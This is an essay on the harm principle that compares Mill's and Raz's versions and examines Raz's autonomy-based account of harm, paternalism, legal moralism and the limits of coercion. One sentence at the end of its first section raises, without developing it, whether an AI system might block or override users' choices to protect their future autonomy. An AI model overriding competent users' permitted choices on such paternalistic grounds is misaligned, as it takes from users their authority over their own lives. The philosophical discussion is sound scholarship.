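# Harm to autonomy as a ground for coercion: Raz's harm principle and AI systems that block users' choices

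## The harm principle and what it was meant to rule out

The harm principle is the claim that preventing harm is the only purpose that can justify coercing someone. Political philosophers and philosophers of law use it to mark how far the state, or society at large, may go in coercing people. John Stuart Mill gave the principle its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). Joseph Raz gave it a rather different form in "Freedom and Autonomy", a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and the two versions differ in cases like the following.

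Paul is a healthy, single, thirty-year-old electrician who has inherited enough money to live on for ten years. After thinking it over, he decides to spend those years playing one online game. He knows that his licence will lapse, that his friends will drift away, that the money will run out, and that at forty he will have few jobs open to him and little practice at anything else. Nobody has tricked or pressured him, nobody depends on him, and he thinks the ten years will be worth it. May anyone stop him? If so, is the justification that stopping him would make him better off, that his neighbours find such a life disgusting, that wasting one's talents is wrong, or that he is harming someone, namely the man he will be at forty?

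### Mill's principle

Mill would leave Paul alone. He held that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Paul's friends may reason with him, plead with him and tell him he is being a fool, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for refusing. Mill applied this to public opinion as well as the law. He thought public opinion could be more oppressive than many governments, because it reaches further into the details of a life and leaves fewer ways to escape. He would therefore object to a campaign to make Paul miserable until he went back to work for the same reason he would object to a law requiring him to.

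People tend to forget how Mill set the scope of the principle. He applied it only to adults in possession of their faculties. He withheld it from what he called "backward" societies, where he accepted despotism so long as it improved people, an exemption that few of his admirers would now defend. He also thought that a person can harm others by doing nothing, so society may sometimes compel people to give evidence in court, bear a fair share of the common defence, or save a life.

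Mill protected conduct that affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. He admitted that anything that affects a man may affect others through him, and said that by conduct affecting "only himself" he meant directly and in the first instance. Critics have strongly challenged this distinction. Paul will pay little tax for ten years and may need public support afterwards, and if that counts as harming others, hardly any choice is protected. Mill needs some way to discount slight or indirect effects, which is harder because he never gave a general definition of harm.

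Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, pointed out that Mill's "one very simple principle" contains at least two principles. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion, which only an extreme pacifist or anarchist disputes. The second is that a person's own good is never a good enough reason. The disagreement is over this negative claim and others like it, which set out the grounds for compulsion that Mill meant to exclude.

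Mill's harm principle was meant to rule out three grounds for coercion: a person's own good, the prevention of offence, and harmless immorality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* gives an example of each. Society may not stop a man from smashing up his own property on the grounds that he will regret it, or that a neighbour feels distaste at knowing what he does. Nor may it ban gladiatorial contests between willing fighters in front of willing spectators simply because such contests are wrong.

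### Coercion, paternalism, moralism and perfectionism

Coercing someone means making him act, or refrain from acting, by force or by a threat that leaves him no reasonable alternative. For example, a judge would coerce Paul by ordering him back to work under threat of prison, but his sister would not be coercing him if she begged him to go back.

Paternalism is interference with a person, against his will, for his own good. It is soft when his choice is not sufficiently voluntary and hard when it is. In a standard example from Mill, an officer sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn him, and grabs him. Mill allowed this soft paternalism because the man presumably does not want to fall into the river. The paternalism becomes hard if the officer explains the danger and keeps holding the man even though he understands it and still wants to cross.

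Much depends on what "sufficiently voluntary" means. Joel Feinberg, in *Social Philosophy*, treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is less voluntary the more it results from ignorance, pressure, compulsion, drink, excitement or immaturity. He gave the example of a patient, Richard Roe, who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly insists that the drug is harmless, he is not choosing to take something harmful, and the state may protect him from his mistake. If he instead wants to be harmed, his wish is so odd that the state may presume something is amiss and hold him back while it finds out. But if he convinces an impartial panel that he is calm and competent, the state must let him go ahead. The panel judges only "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise.

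Feinberg found a third version harder. Roe grants that the drug will probably injure him and says the pleasure is worth it. If the drug bought an hour of mild euphoria followed by an agonising death, Feinberg would again presume that the choice was not voluntary. But the drug might instead work like nicotine, with the damage arriving after twenty or thirty years, and plenty of ordinary people knowingly make that trade. The state may keep presenting them with the ugly medical facts, and perhaps tax the habit, but it may not ban the drug, because a ban would replace the user's informed judgement of what is worthwhile with the state's own. Paul closely resembles this last Roe. A soft paternalist could delay him long enough to check that he understands what he is giving up and is not, for example, severely depressed, but would then have to let him go ahead.

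Legal moralism, which is easily confused with paternalism, is the view that the wrongness of conduct is itself a reason to prohibit it, even if it harms no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates the view with "dwarf tossing", a barroom contest in which paid and padded volunteers with dwarfism are thrown for distance. A legal moralist can support a ban just because the activity is wrong, without claiming that it injures the volunteers physically or morally. Someone who wants the ban because taking part corrupts the volunteers' characters is a special kind of paternalist, since the concern is still for the volunteers.

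Legal moralists usually treat the wrongness of an act as one reason to criminalise it, to be weighed against others. Patrick Devlin, the English judge who started the modern debate in the 1950s and 1960s, wanted lawmakers to weigh immorality against privacy and individual liberty. Michael Moore, a contemporary legal moralist, grants that there is some reason to criminalise even treachery between friends, but argues that the drawbacks of doing so outweigh it. So a defender of the harm principle and a legal moralist may well agree about which laws to have, but they disagree about whether harmless wrongness should count at all as a reason to criminalise.

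Perfectionism is the view that governments may act on judgements about which lives and pursuits are good. A government that pays for evening classes because it thinks learning a craft is a better use of Paul's time than his game is acting on a perfectionist ground. Believers in state neutrality deny that governments may do this. They would allow a government to fund the same classes to reduce unemployment, but not because craftsmanship makes for a better life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some of them would lift the restriction where the citizens concerned consent, others where society broadly agrees about what is good. In another version, the state should not justify its actions by appealing to ideals over which reasonable people differ.

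Perfectionism need not involve coercion, as the evening classes show, so someone can be a perfectionist and also accept a harm principle, as Raz does. Robert George, in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991), describes him as holding that the law should discourage victimless immorality without making it a crime.

### Four harm principles, not one

The writers most closely associated with the harm principle hold different principles. The table follows one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the limits of law and adds a qualification for Feinberg.

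| | Harm to others | Offence to others | Harm to oneself | Immorality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feinberg | Yes | Yes | No, if the choice is voluntary | No |
| Hart | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Raz | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |

A "yes" means only that the writer accepts the ground as a legitimate reason for coercion. Acting on it may still be a bad idea in a particular case, because a law would not work or would cost too much.

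Feinberg thought of himself as Mill's heir, but he reluctantly added offence to harm as a ground for prohibition. He was moved by examples such as a sexually explicit billboard in Times Square, which injures nobody but which even a devoted liberal would have trouble defending. He limited this ground with two tests: nearly anyone chosen at random would have to be offended, and people would have to be unable to avoid the experience without unreasonable trouble. It gives no reason to stop Paul, who plays behind his own front door. The table's entry on harm to oneself needs its qualification because, as Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg did accept preventing self-harm as a good reason for prohibition when the conduct is less than substantially voluntary.

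H.L.A. Hart, the legal philosopher who answered Devlin, departed further from Mill. He thought Mill had carried his protests against paternalism to lengths that now looked "fantastic". In Hart's view, people had become less confident that individuals know their own interests best, and more aware of the many things that can make an apparently free choice less significant.

Raz sided with Hart here. He spoke of his own "ready embrace of various paternalistic measures", and thought it "senseless to formulate either a general pro- or a general anti-paternalistic conclusion". In his version of the harm principle, the law may use its coercive power only to prevent harm, but the harm need not be to others.

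Raz makes two changes to Mill's principle. He is best known for the first, which redefines harm. On his account, to harm a person is, roughly, to damage his autonomy, his ability to be part author of his own life by choosing among an adequate range of valuable options. The second change is to drop the requirement that the harm be to others. With only the first change, the principle would still protect Paul from coercion, because he may be harming himself by shrinking his own prospects but is not harming anyone else. With only the second, and harm still understood as physical injury or theft, the principle would allow seatbelt laws, but it is doubtful that it would cover Paul, who has been neither injured nor robbed. Both changes are needed before his future lack of options clearly counts as the sort of thing that could justify coercing him.

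Hart and Raz both thought that a person's own good could justify coercing them, but that the state should often refrain because the reasons against interfering are stronger in the case at hand. Mill did not count the person's own good as a reason for compulsion at all. Rejecting legal moralism is about all that the four writers have in common.

### What a harm principle is for

Mill wanted two things from his principle, and it is possible to get one without the other.

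Mill wanted to limit society's power over the individual. He thought people had no settled test of when government may interfere. Some wanted it to step in wherever it could do good, while others would put up with almost any evil rather than give it more to do, and each side was wrong about as often as the other. Democracy had not solved the problem, because the people who exercise power are not always the people subject to it. He expected society's power over the individual to keep growing unless people could raise "a strong barrier of moral conviction" against it.

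To act as a barrier, a principle has to exclude some reasons before anyone starts weighing. Officials and voters who disagree about how to live, and who feel certain that they are right, also have to be able to use it. Harm looked like a promising place to draw the line because a beating or a theft is bad on almost anyone's view of a good life. But John Gray, quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, compared Mill's principle to a trip-wire. Until a person harms others, society may not restrain him at all, but after that even a trivial harm could license a heavy restraint. This seems right about the principle on its own. Feinberg's version gives more protection, since he also asks whether some other means would work as well without greater drawbacks.

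Mill's other aim was to explain why certain liberties deserve protection when others, such as driving at any speed one likes, do not. His list covers freedom of thought and the closely related freedom of speech; freedom to follow one's own tastes and plan of life; and freedom to join with others for purposes that harm no one. He based their protection on utility "in the largest sense", meaning the lasting interests of human beings as creatures capable of improvement, rather than on abstract rights. Philosophers have long disputed whether utility can support so strict a principle. If suppressing a harmless practice would make people happier on the whole, a utilitarian seems to have good reason to suppress it. One common reply is that societies do better in the long run by treating the harm principle as fixed than by recalculating utility in each case. Gray defended a reply of this kind in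 a book and later gave it up.

A harm principle should both limit power and explain why liberty matters. A rule that forbade the police to enter houses on Tuesdays would limit power but explain nothing. A theory could also explain well why liberty matters but still let a minister do whatever he can describe as serving it. Raz's version ties harm directly to what he thinks makes liberty valuable, which is a good start on the explanation. But nearly every foolish choice removes some of the chooser's later options, and a principle that counts all such losses as harms might not restrain anyone.

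If harm means damage to autonomy, and people can harm themselves, may others coerce someone like Paul to protect the autonomy he would have at forty? Would a principle that allows this still limit anything? And would the same argument entitle an AI system to block or override choices that erode its user's future autonomy?

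## How Raz defines autonomy and harm

Raz distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from an autonomous life. A person has the capacity if he is able to direct his own life, and his life is autonomous if he has actually directed it, by making decisions over the years and living with them. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, observes that people who think of autonomy as a matter of rights care mainly about the capacity, regardless of whether or how anyone uses it. Raz, by contrast, thinks the capacity is valuable only because using it is valuable.

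Raz judges a life partly by how it came about. Two village doctors may do the same work and be equally content with it. But if one chose medicine over music and farming, while the other's parents never let her consider anything else, only the first is in this respect part author of her life.

A single major free choice is not enough to make a life autonomous either. Feinberg distinguished living autonomously from living a life one autonomously chose, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, illustrates the difference with Mill's remarks on polygamous marriage among the Mormons. Mill believed that the women entered these marriages freely and that the marriages then enslaved them. If he was right about both, they had freely chosen lives that were not autonomous. Raz describes autonomy as people shaping their lives "through successive decisions throughout their lives", so he has to accept that someone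 can freely give up her autonomy.

### The three conditions

Raz thinks a person needs three things to live autonomously: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The mental abilities include rational competence, the ability to plan, and some self-awareness. Very young children lack these abilities, as do people too ill to form or follow a plan.

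Independence concerns how other people treat the chooser. A salesman who uses a widow's grief to sell her an annuity may leave her free to buy any other annuity, or none, but he has manipulated her, and to that extent the purchase is his doing rather than hers. Coercion usually removes options, but Raz objects to more than their loss. Burra reports that Raz thinks two people can face exactly the same choice, one because of natural conditions and the other because somebody deliberately interfered, and that only the interference always invades autonomy.

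Wall doubts that this difference is very large. A driver who gives up a parking space loses the same space whether a stranger threatens to damage the car or honestly warns that builders are working overhead. Wall grants that wrongful interference also makes the remaining options worse, especially if it comes from a spouse or an employer. If it comes from the government of a large modern state, he thinks this extra harm is close to nothing. Raz's case against state coercion rests partly on the harm being much larger.

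Raz says most about options, which he explains with two imaginary people. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a pit and cannot get out. He has enough food and water to live on, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as whether to eat now or later. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Any decision she gets wrong would kill her, so she can think about nothing except staying alive. Neither of them is autonomous. Nobody is coercing or manipulating them, and both may be perfectly rational, so the problem must be their options.

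### Why adequacy is not a count of options

Raz concludes from cases like these that a person needs some choices with lasting and pervasive consequences, such as careers and friends, and some small ones, such as when to comb his hair. His options must be varied enough for him to exercise, over his life, all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, including moving about, using the senses, imagination and affection, and occupying the mind. He must also be free to leave any of these capacities undeveloped. And the need to protect the life he already has must not dominate his choices. If a gangster threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the pianist could refuse and might well find another satisfying career. Raz still counts the pianist's options as inadequate, because all but one would probably end the life he has.

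The number of options a person loses doesn't show how serious the loss is for their autonomy. Suppose Anna could enter any of twelve careers and a change in the law closes one of them. Ben lives in a remote town where he can work only in the mine or on the fishing boats, and the mine shuts. Each has lost one career, but Ben's loss is far more serious for his autonomy because he no longer has any choice about how to earn his living, while Anna still has eleven careers to choose from.

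How serious a loss is also depends on more than the proportion of options lost. Anna's loss might be serious if her other eleven careers were near-identical clerical jobs and the twelfth was the only one that called for any imagination, or if she had already spent fifteen years in the career that closed. Wall calls the options a person must keep to go on living the life he has chosen "vital options". His example is a man who has built his life around a family farm. When market pressure drives the farm out of business, the man may have many other jobs open to him, but none would let him carry on with that life. Raz makes the same point when he says that people become less able to replace a project the longer and more deeply they are committed to it.

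Wall also gives two reasons why adding options can fail to help. First, people sometimes want to close off their own options, as they do when they marry, and a policy of maximizing everyone's options would treat even a happy marriage as a problem. Second, some options are so enticing that they draw people away from plans they care about. His extreme example is the song of the Sirens, which nobody who hears it can resist, but milder temptations can also lead people to do things they had decided, on reflection, to avoid.

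Raz called the question of what makes a range of options adequate "an enormously difficult problem". Wall objects that the Old Order Amish have ways to move about, use their senses, love people and occupy their minds, yet he thinks their community surely fails to give them an adequate range of options. Raz could lengthen the list of capacities, but it is not clear that any list would give the right answer in every case. A list of generic human drives also leaves out differences between individuals, and a test of whether someone has enough options does not show whether he would be better off with more.

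This vagueness matters in intermediate cases. The Man in the Pit clearly lacks adequate options, even without a precise threshold. But Paul at forty could perhaps renew his licence, retrain, and make new friends. His options would certainly be worse than they are now, and reasonable people could disagree about whether they would be inadequate.

### Options to do evil

Raz holds that autonomy "is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". A successful swindler may be as much the author of his life as anyone else, but Raz sees no value in that. A law against fraud can therefore remove one of the swindler's options without depriving him of any autonomy worth having. It also takes nothing of value from honest people, since they can be fully autonomous while choosing among acceptable options. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, applies the point to governments, which may remove some bad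 options or discourage people from taking them without reducing the value of anyone's autonomy, as long as they do not infringe basic liberties.

This helps Raz with a problem that faces anyone who values freedom as such. Religious freedom presumably matters more than the freedom to be cruel to animals, but if all freedom is valuable, both have some value. Raz can say that the freedom to be cruel contributes nothing to a valuable autonomous life.

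Wall thinks Raz's claims about bad options are too strong. His counterexample is Bernard Williams's portrait of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is immoral, but painting is a worthwhile pursuit to which Gauguin has already given much of his life, and in the story he can pursue it properly only by going. If someone had locked him up in Paris, he would have lost something of real value to his autonomy, even though he had no claim to treat his family that way. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about Raz's claims.

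The objection seems right, but its effect on Raz's position is limited. Gauguin's immoral option is valuable because of the painting it makes possible, and torturing a cat makes nothing of comparable value possible. Raz could say that a person who loses an immoral option loses nothing of value if nothing worthwhile depends on it. He would then have to look at what each prohibition takes away besides the wrongdoing.

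Wall largely agrees with Raz about options that are pointless but not wicked, such as splitting pebbles on a beach. If Paul's game is like that, Raz must say that banning it would remove no valuable option, although the force used to stop him might still invade his autonomy. If the game involves skill, invention and friendship, as many games do, a ban would also remove a good option that Paul is pursuing to excess.

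### From diminished prospects to what people are due

Raz defines harm in one sentence: "To harm a person is to diminish his prospects, to affect adversely his possibilities." On this view, a broken wrist harms a violinist because of what she can no longer do, and a thief who takes her savings harms her because she can no longer do what the money would have allowed. The definition covers the familiar harms that damage people's ability to run their lives, and it also extends the idea of harm in four ways.

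Raz thinks that depriving people of opportunities, or of the ability to use them, is a way of harming them. Suppose an official secretly removes a young man's name from a list of applicants for apprenticeships. The young man feels no pain, loses no property and never finds out, but on Raz's view the official has still harmed him.

Frustrating a person's project also counts as harm. If a rival burns a historian's notes a month before she would have finished her book, he harms her even if she could write a dozen others, because she had already made this book part of her life and can no longer finish it.

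Raz also counts failing to give people what they are due as harm. He thinks we can harm people by leaving them worse off than they should be. This is broader than the common assumption that harming someone means leaving him worse off than he was before. On Raz's view, a teacher who spends the whole year reading the newspaper harms his pupils even though they know no less in June than they did in September, because they should have learned to read by then.

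Raz can say that the idle teacher harmed his pupils, because he owed them lessons and did not give them. This holds even if the school would otherwise have hired somebody equally idle, though comparing the pupils with how they would have been without him would then show no harm. A stranger who could have paid for private lessons did not harm them by keeping his money, because he owed them nothing.

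To use this test, one needs to know beforehand what people owe each other. Philosophers call a definition of harm moralised if it depends on a prior account of rights or duties. Raz accepts this dependence. He says that calling an action harmful implies that it is at least prima facie wrong, and that the idea of harm gets its specific content from a moral theory. Tahzib objects in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that this leaves the harm principle with almost nothing to explain.

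Finally, Raz's harm principle covers harm to anyone, including the person coerced. A man who drinks until he can no longer plan a week ahead has diminished his own prospects, just as a poisoner might have. This fits a little awkwardly with the claim that harming is prima facie wrong. Unlike the idle teacher, the drinker has not clearly wronged anyone, unless people can owe things to themselves. Raz could perhaps reply that the drinker has a strong reason not to ruin his own prospects, and that acting against it is wrong enough to fit the claim, but someone who thinks all wrongs are wrongs to others will not accept that.

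The one-sentence definition is also too broad, since taken literally it counts almost every disappointment as harm. Anna's prospects shrink a little when she loses one of twelve careers, a job candidate's shrink when a better candidate is hired, and a burglar's shrink when a householder fits a lock. Raz's view makes better sense if autonomy-based harm means worsening people's options, or their ability to use them, compared with what they are due. Nobody owes the burglar an unlocked door or the weaker candidate a job. Anna is due an adequate range of careers, which she still has. On this reading, the official, the rival and the teacher have all done harm, but the householder has not.

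### How a government can harm people by doing nothing

Raz applies the idea of harm by omission to governments. He means to show that a state can tax people in order to give others better options without breaking the harm principle. Tahzib quotes the core of the argument, which runs as follows with its assumptions filled in:

1. People have an interest in living valuable autonomous lives.
2. This interest is weighty enough to give the government a duty to create conditions in which people have an adequate range of valuable options and the opportunity to choose among them.
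3. Anyone who fails in a duty to improve a person's situation harms that person, even if he ends up no worse off than before.
4. So a government that fails to provide these conditions harms the people who lack them.
5. The harm principle permits coercion to prevent harm.
6. So the government may, consistently with the harm principle, use coercion to provide these conditions.

Suppose that, after the mine in Ben's town shuts, the government could open a technical college there but does not. The decision leaves Ben no worse off than he was the day before. But if the government owed him an adequate choice of occupation, it has harmed him by leaving him without one, and it may tax people elsewhere in the country to put this right.

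An obvious worry is that the government taxes one person to prevent a harm done by another. Millians are used to the state coercing someone because he is about to hurt somebody, but a taxpayer in a distant city has never heard of Ben, and the government is failing him. Raz answers that citizens themselves have duties to support one another's autonomy, and that tax laws make those duties definite and enforce them. On this view, a taxpayer who refuses to pay her share harms people like Ben. Anyone who denies that the taxpayer owes Ben anything will reject the argument, and Raz's definition of harm gives him no independent way to persuade them, because under that definition she harms Ben only if she owes him something.

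The step from people's interests to the government's duty can also be questioned. Wall distinguishes an interest in having an option from a claim to it. The family farmer has a strong interest in keeping his way of life, but other people might have to pay a great deal for food to let him keep it. Their interests count too, so he may have no claim to it. As Burra notes, Raz does not think people have a right to autonomy as such. His argument requires only that they be owed an adequate range of options. But if Wall is right, some people need a particular option to live autonomously, and a government might do everything it owes them and still leave them without that option.

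The duty could be extensive, because many options depend on institutions that no individual can supply for himself. Anyone can draw buildings, but being an architect requires a society that recognises the profession. Similarly, two people can live together without anyone's help, but they cannot be married without the institution of marriage. The duty also extends beyond careers and family life. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, use Raz's requirement of adequate options to justify environmental conservation.

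Still, the argument would not justify every tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Raz as saying that taxation is justified only so far as it is "useful for the promotion and protection of autonomy for all". A tax to build a gold statue of the prime minister would fail that test. A tax to subsidise opera is a harder case, because opera may be excellent, yet people might have an adequate range of options without it.

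### Pain, animals and people who cannot be autonomous

Although the definition is broad, it seems to leave out some of the clearest harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for pain, cruelty to animals, and the mistreatment of people who lack the capacity for autonomy because of a mental disorder.

Suppose a man holds a stranger down and gives her an injection that causes ten minutes of agony. It does no lasting damage, and afterwards she has no memory of the attack and no fear of going out. Her career, friendships and savings are unaffected. Almost anyone would say he harmed her badly, but it is hard to name a prospect he diminished.

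A defender of Raz could reply that severe pain is incapacitating, but incapacity can't be the whole of the harm. During the ten minutes of pain, the woman who was injected could not deliberate or attend to anything else, much like the Hounded Woman. The reply does cover a great deal of real cruelty, since torture and chronic pain often damage people's ability to run their lives for years. But an injection that painlessly put her to sleep for ten minutes would incapacitate her for just as long, and it would plainly be less harmful.

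Appealing to independence doesn't explain why the agony is worse either, because the attacker and the man with the sleeping drug both subjected her to their will. Nor does it explain the harm done by a careless dentist who starts drilling before the anaesthetic has worked, since he hurts his patient without wishing to control her.

Animals are a harder problem. A dog is not autonomous on any standard account, so beating it cannot set back its autonomy. Raz can say that a ban on beating dogs takes nothing of value from the man who wants to beat them. But the harm principle permits coercive laws only if they prevent harm, and this reply does not show that the ban prevents any.

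Raz could defend a ban on cruelty to animals by arguing that people who are cruel to animals tend to become cruel to people. The case for the ban would then depend on a psychological claim that might be false, and even if it were true, it would be a strange reason for stopping someone from beating a dog. Or he could agree with Devlin that the law may prohibit cruelty to animals simply because it is wrong. But then preventing harm would no longer be the only purpose that can justify coercion, and a legal moralist would ask why other wrongs should be treated differently. He could also say that the harm principle covers only the treatment of autonomous beings, but then some other principle must explain why the law may coerce people for the sake of dogs.

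The definition works fairly well for children and for people with treatable illnesses. Parents who keep a girl out of school limit the options she will have at twenty. A hospital that refuses to treat a man's psychosis may prevent him from recovering the abilities he needs to direct his life.

Raz's account has difficulty with profound and permanent disability. A defender can fairly point out that autonomy comes in degrees, and that many people who could never manage a bank account have firm views about what they eat, where they live and whom they see. Carers who ignore these views for no good reason do harm these people on Raz's account. But this reply does not cover people who have no such capacity at all. For those who have a little, it also has the ugly implication that the less autonomy someone is capable of, the less a person harms her by hitting her.

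The most promising reply is to accept that damage to autonomy is one kind of harm and suffering is another. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* offers a partial model by combining two accounts. On the comparative account, people suffer harm when something leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the non-comparative account, they suffer harm when they are in a state that is bad in itself, such as agony, whatever the alternative was. A follower of Raz could similarly say that the stranger, the dog and the disabled woman suffered harm because they were in pain, and that the young man who lost his apprenticeship suffered harm because he lost an opportunity. Raz's idea of what people are due could also support this reply, since people are surely due protection from agony as well as a decent choice of careers.

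This classifies the cases correctly, but it weakens the connection between harm and autonomy that made Raz's definition attractive. He wants to explain the limits on coercion by appealing to one value, autonomy. Coercion invades autonomy, so protecting autonomy may justify coercion. If relieving suffering can also justify coercion, he needs a further argument for why preventing worthless or degrading lives cannot. He also has to limit what counts as a harm. Some lists of what is good for people include moral goodness, and if losing that is a harm, then immorality harms the person who commits it, and the legal moralist can justify most of the coercion he wanted.

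The two kinds of harm can also conflict within one life. A dying novelist may refuse sedation because she wants a clear head to finish her last chapter. Sedating her would relieve her pain but end the project she cares about most. Anyone who counts both the pain and the loss of the project as harms needs some way to weigh them. They should probably let her decide, but that does not follow from the plural account alone.

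These drawbacks seem acceptable, since denying that agony is harmful in itself would be much worse. But adding suffering to the list does not help settle Paul's case, because he enjoys the game. The harm he may be doing to himself is still the loss of the options he would have had at forty.

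## Why Raz restricts coercion when governments may promote the good

Raz's definition of harm does not explain why preventing harm should be the only purpose that can justify coercion. This is harder for Raz to explain than for most liberals, because he wants governments to help people live well. John Stanton-Ife's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the limits of law quotes him as seeing "no fundamental principled inhibition on governments acting for any moral reason". Raz thinks it makes no sense to call something good and then deny that this is a reason to do anything about it. Presumably the same goes for calling something bad.

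Suppose six men meet in a locked room every Friday to laugh at old newsreels of public executions. The people in the films died long ago and have no living relatives. Nobody else knows about the club, and the men treat everyone decently for the rest of the week. If this is repugnant, a government that may act for any moral reason has a reason to stop it. Raz says that governments may, and sometimes must, eliminate repugnant opportunities. But he would not let the government threaten the men with prison, because they are not harming anyone.

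Raz limits the means a government may use, not its aims. A government may pay for a better film club, teach schoolchildren why executions are not funny, and refuse the six men a grant, but it may not force them to stop. In *Freedom and Autonomy* he presents this as a perfectionism that renounces coercion and focuses on maintaining the conditions in which pluralism and autonomy can flourish.

### Two arguments against coercion

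Raz therefore has to show what is wrong with coercion in particular. He gives two arguments, both very briefly, so some of the steps below are reconstruction. One starts from independence:

1. Coercing someone subjects his will to somebody else's.
2. Independence is one of the conditions of autonomy, so coercion invades his autonomy even if it costs him no option worth having.
3. Coercion also expresses "a relation of domination and an attitude of disrespect for the coerced individual".
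4. Only the prevention of harm can justify treating someone in this way.
5. So the state may coerce people only to prevent harm.

The other starts from what criminal penalties do to people:

1. Criminal penalties are "a global and indiscriminate invasion of autonomy", because they damage a person's options across his whole life.
2. There is no practical way to coerce someone that takes away only his repugnant options and leaves the others alone.
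3. So a state that punishes people for worthless pursuits also takes valuable options away from them.
4. Only the prevention of harm can justify doing this.
5. So the state may punish people only to prevent harm.

Both arguments depend on their fourth step, which Raz discusses least. A legal moralist could accept all the earlier steps and reply that stopping a serious enough wrong also justifies coercion.

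### How much autonomy penalties take away

The argument from penalties works best for prison. Stanton-Ife cites Richard Lippke's list of what imprisonment involves: restricted movement, discomfort, idleness, separation from family and friends, close bureaucratic control, and loss of privacy. If one of the six men went to prison for two years, he would lose his Fridays at the club, but he might also lose his job, his marriage and his Wednesday choir. Prison would damage his good options far more than his bad one.

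But courts have many other penalties, including fines, community service orders and electronic tags. Stanton-Ife's example is Jermaine Pennant, an English footballer convicted of drink-driving, whose sentence required him to wear a tag. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes him starting a top-division match for Birmingham against Spurs while serving his sentence. The referee decided the tag was safe as long as Pennant padded it under his sock. Pennant was living a life many young men dream of, and nobody would say he lacked an adequate range of valuable options.

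Raz accepts that some forms of coercion are less severe than others, but holds that they all invade autonomy and that "at least in this world" they all do it fairly indiscriminately. He seems right that they are indiscriminate. Money is useful for almost everything, so a fine slightly reduces almost all of a person's options. A community order takes up a man's Saturday mornings whether he would have spent them watching newsreels or teaching his daughter to swim.

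However, a penalty can be indiscriminate without doing much damage. Raz's own test is whether a person still has an adequate range of options, and most people who pay a modest fine do. Stanton-Ife illustrates this with tobacco. The philosopher Robert Adams opposed serious criminal penalties for smoking but thought the state could discourage it in other ways, perhaps with higher taxes. Stanton-Ife imagines a state that abolishes a heavy tobacco tax, makes smoking a crime, and sets the fines so low that even the most persistent offender pays less in fines than he used to pay in tax. The offence carries about as much stigma as a parking ticket. If this law wrongs the smoker, it does not do so by reducing his options, since he can afford more than before.

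A defender of Raz could say that the threat of prison backs all the milder penalties. In many legal systems, one of the six men may be jailed if he refuses to pay his fine and then disobeys a court order to pay it. But this only shows that the few people who keep refusing will suffer a global invasion of their autonomy. A state could avoid even that by deducting the fine from their wages and taking no further action.

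Raz could also limit the argument to prison. Stanton-Ife considers a harm principle that governs only imprisonment, together with a rule that lawmakers should be careful about lesser penalties. This is sensible, but it gives up most of what people wanted from a harm principle, because the government could still fine the six men every Friday for the rest of their lives, even though it could not imprison them.

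The argument also weakens as coercion becomes more precise. It already applies only weakly to people who obey the law. A man who leaves the club for fear of prison loses the club but keeps his job, his marriage and his choir. Raz could answer that bad options are often mixed up with good ones, so that it is hard to remove the bad without damaging the good. The six men may be one another's closest friends, and a ban might end the friendships along with the newsreels. This is often true and gives lawmakers good reason to hesitate, but how much good a ban destroys varies from case to case.

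Suppose a court could make each man wear a tag that did nothing except sound an alarm whenever he sat down to watch an execution for fun. He could still meet his friends in the same room. The argument from penalties would give almost no reason to object to the tag. Raz concedes this with the phrase "at least in this world", which makes the argument depend on how crude the available methods are. Anyone who would still object to such a precise tag must have some other reason.

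Stanton-Ife has a further objection, which applies even to long prison sentences. If a penalty is a global invasion of autonomy, the state needs a very strong justification for imposing it, but this doesn't show what kind of justification it needs. Ten years in prison for stealing a sandwich would be monstrous because the sentence is grossly disproportionate to the theft, even though theft is harmful and the sentence would prevent some of it. A legal moralist could make the same complaint about ten years in prison for watching newsreels as easily as Raz could.

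### Whether coercion is disrespectful

The argument from independence does not depend on how many options people lose. Stanton-Ife gives the example of a willing slave who does worthwhile work and would choose to do the same things if he were free. His master may allow him plenty of good options, but he isn't autonomous, because everything he does is subject to his master's will.

Raz also explains why coercion is disrespectful even when it has hardly any effect. Coercion and manipulation usually reduce people's options or distort how they make decisions. Raz thinks societies have therefore developed a convention that treats coercion as a sign of disregard or even contempt, whatever its consequences in a particular case. Similarly, spitting may have become an insult because it is dirty and can spread disease, but spitting at a man's feet insults him even if the spit doesn't touch him. On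 this view, the cheap tobacco fine could still insult the smoker.

Raz admits that the convention has exceptions, such as dragging back someone who is about to step in front of a car. But Stanton-Ife asks how anyone can know whether a given law falls under the convention or an exception. He also asks what guarantees that the convention will condemn coercion against harmless immorality while allowing coercion against harm. Conventions come from what people happen to think, so in a town where everyone despises the club, people might see nothing contemptuous in closing it and might regard a speed camera as an outrage.

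Someone could also fully accept the account of symbolic meaning and still reject the harm principle. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen gives a very similar account of slavery. He thinks slavery insults people's dignity even in the unusual case of a slave who is as well off as a free man and has as much choice, because slavery has come to stand for the indignity it normally involves. He concludes that the criminal law should protect dignity and that a dignity principle should replace the harm principle.

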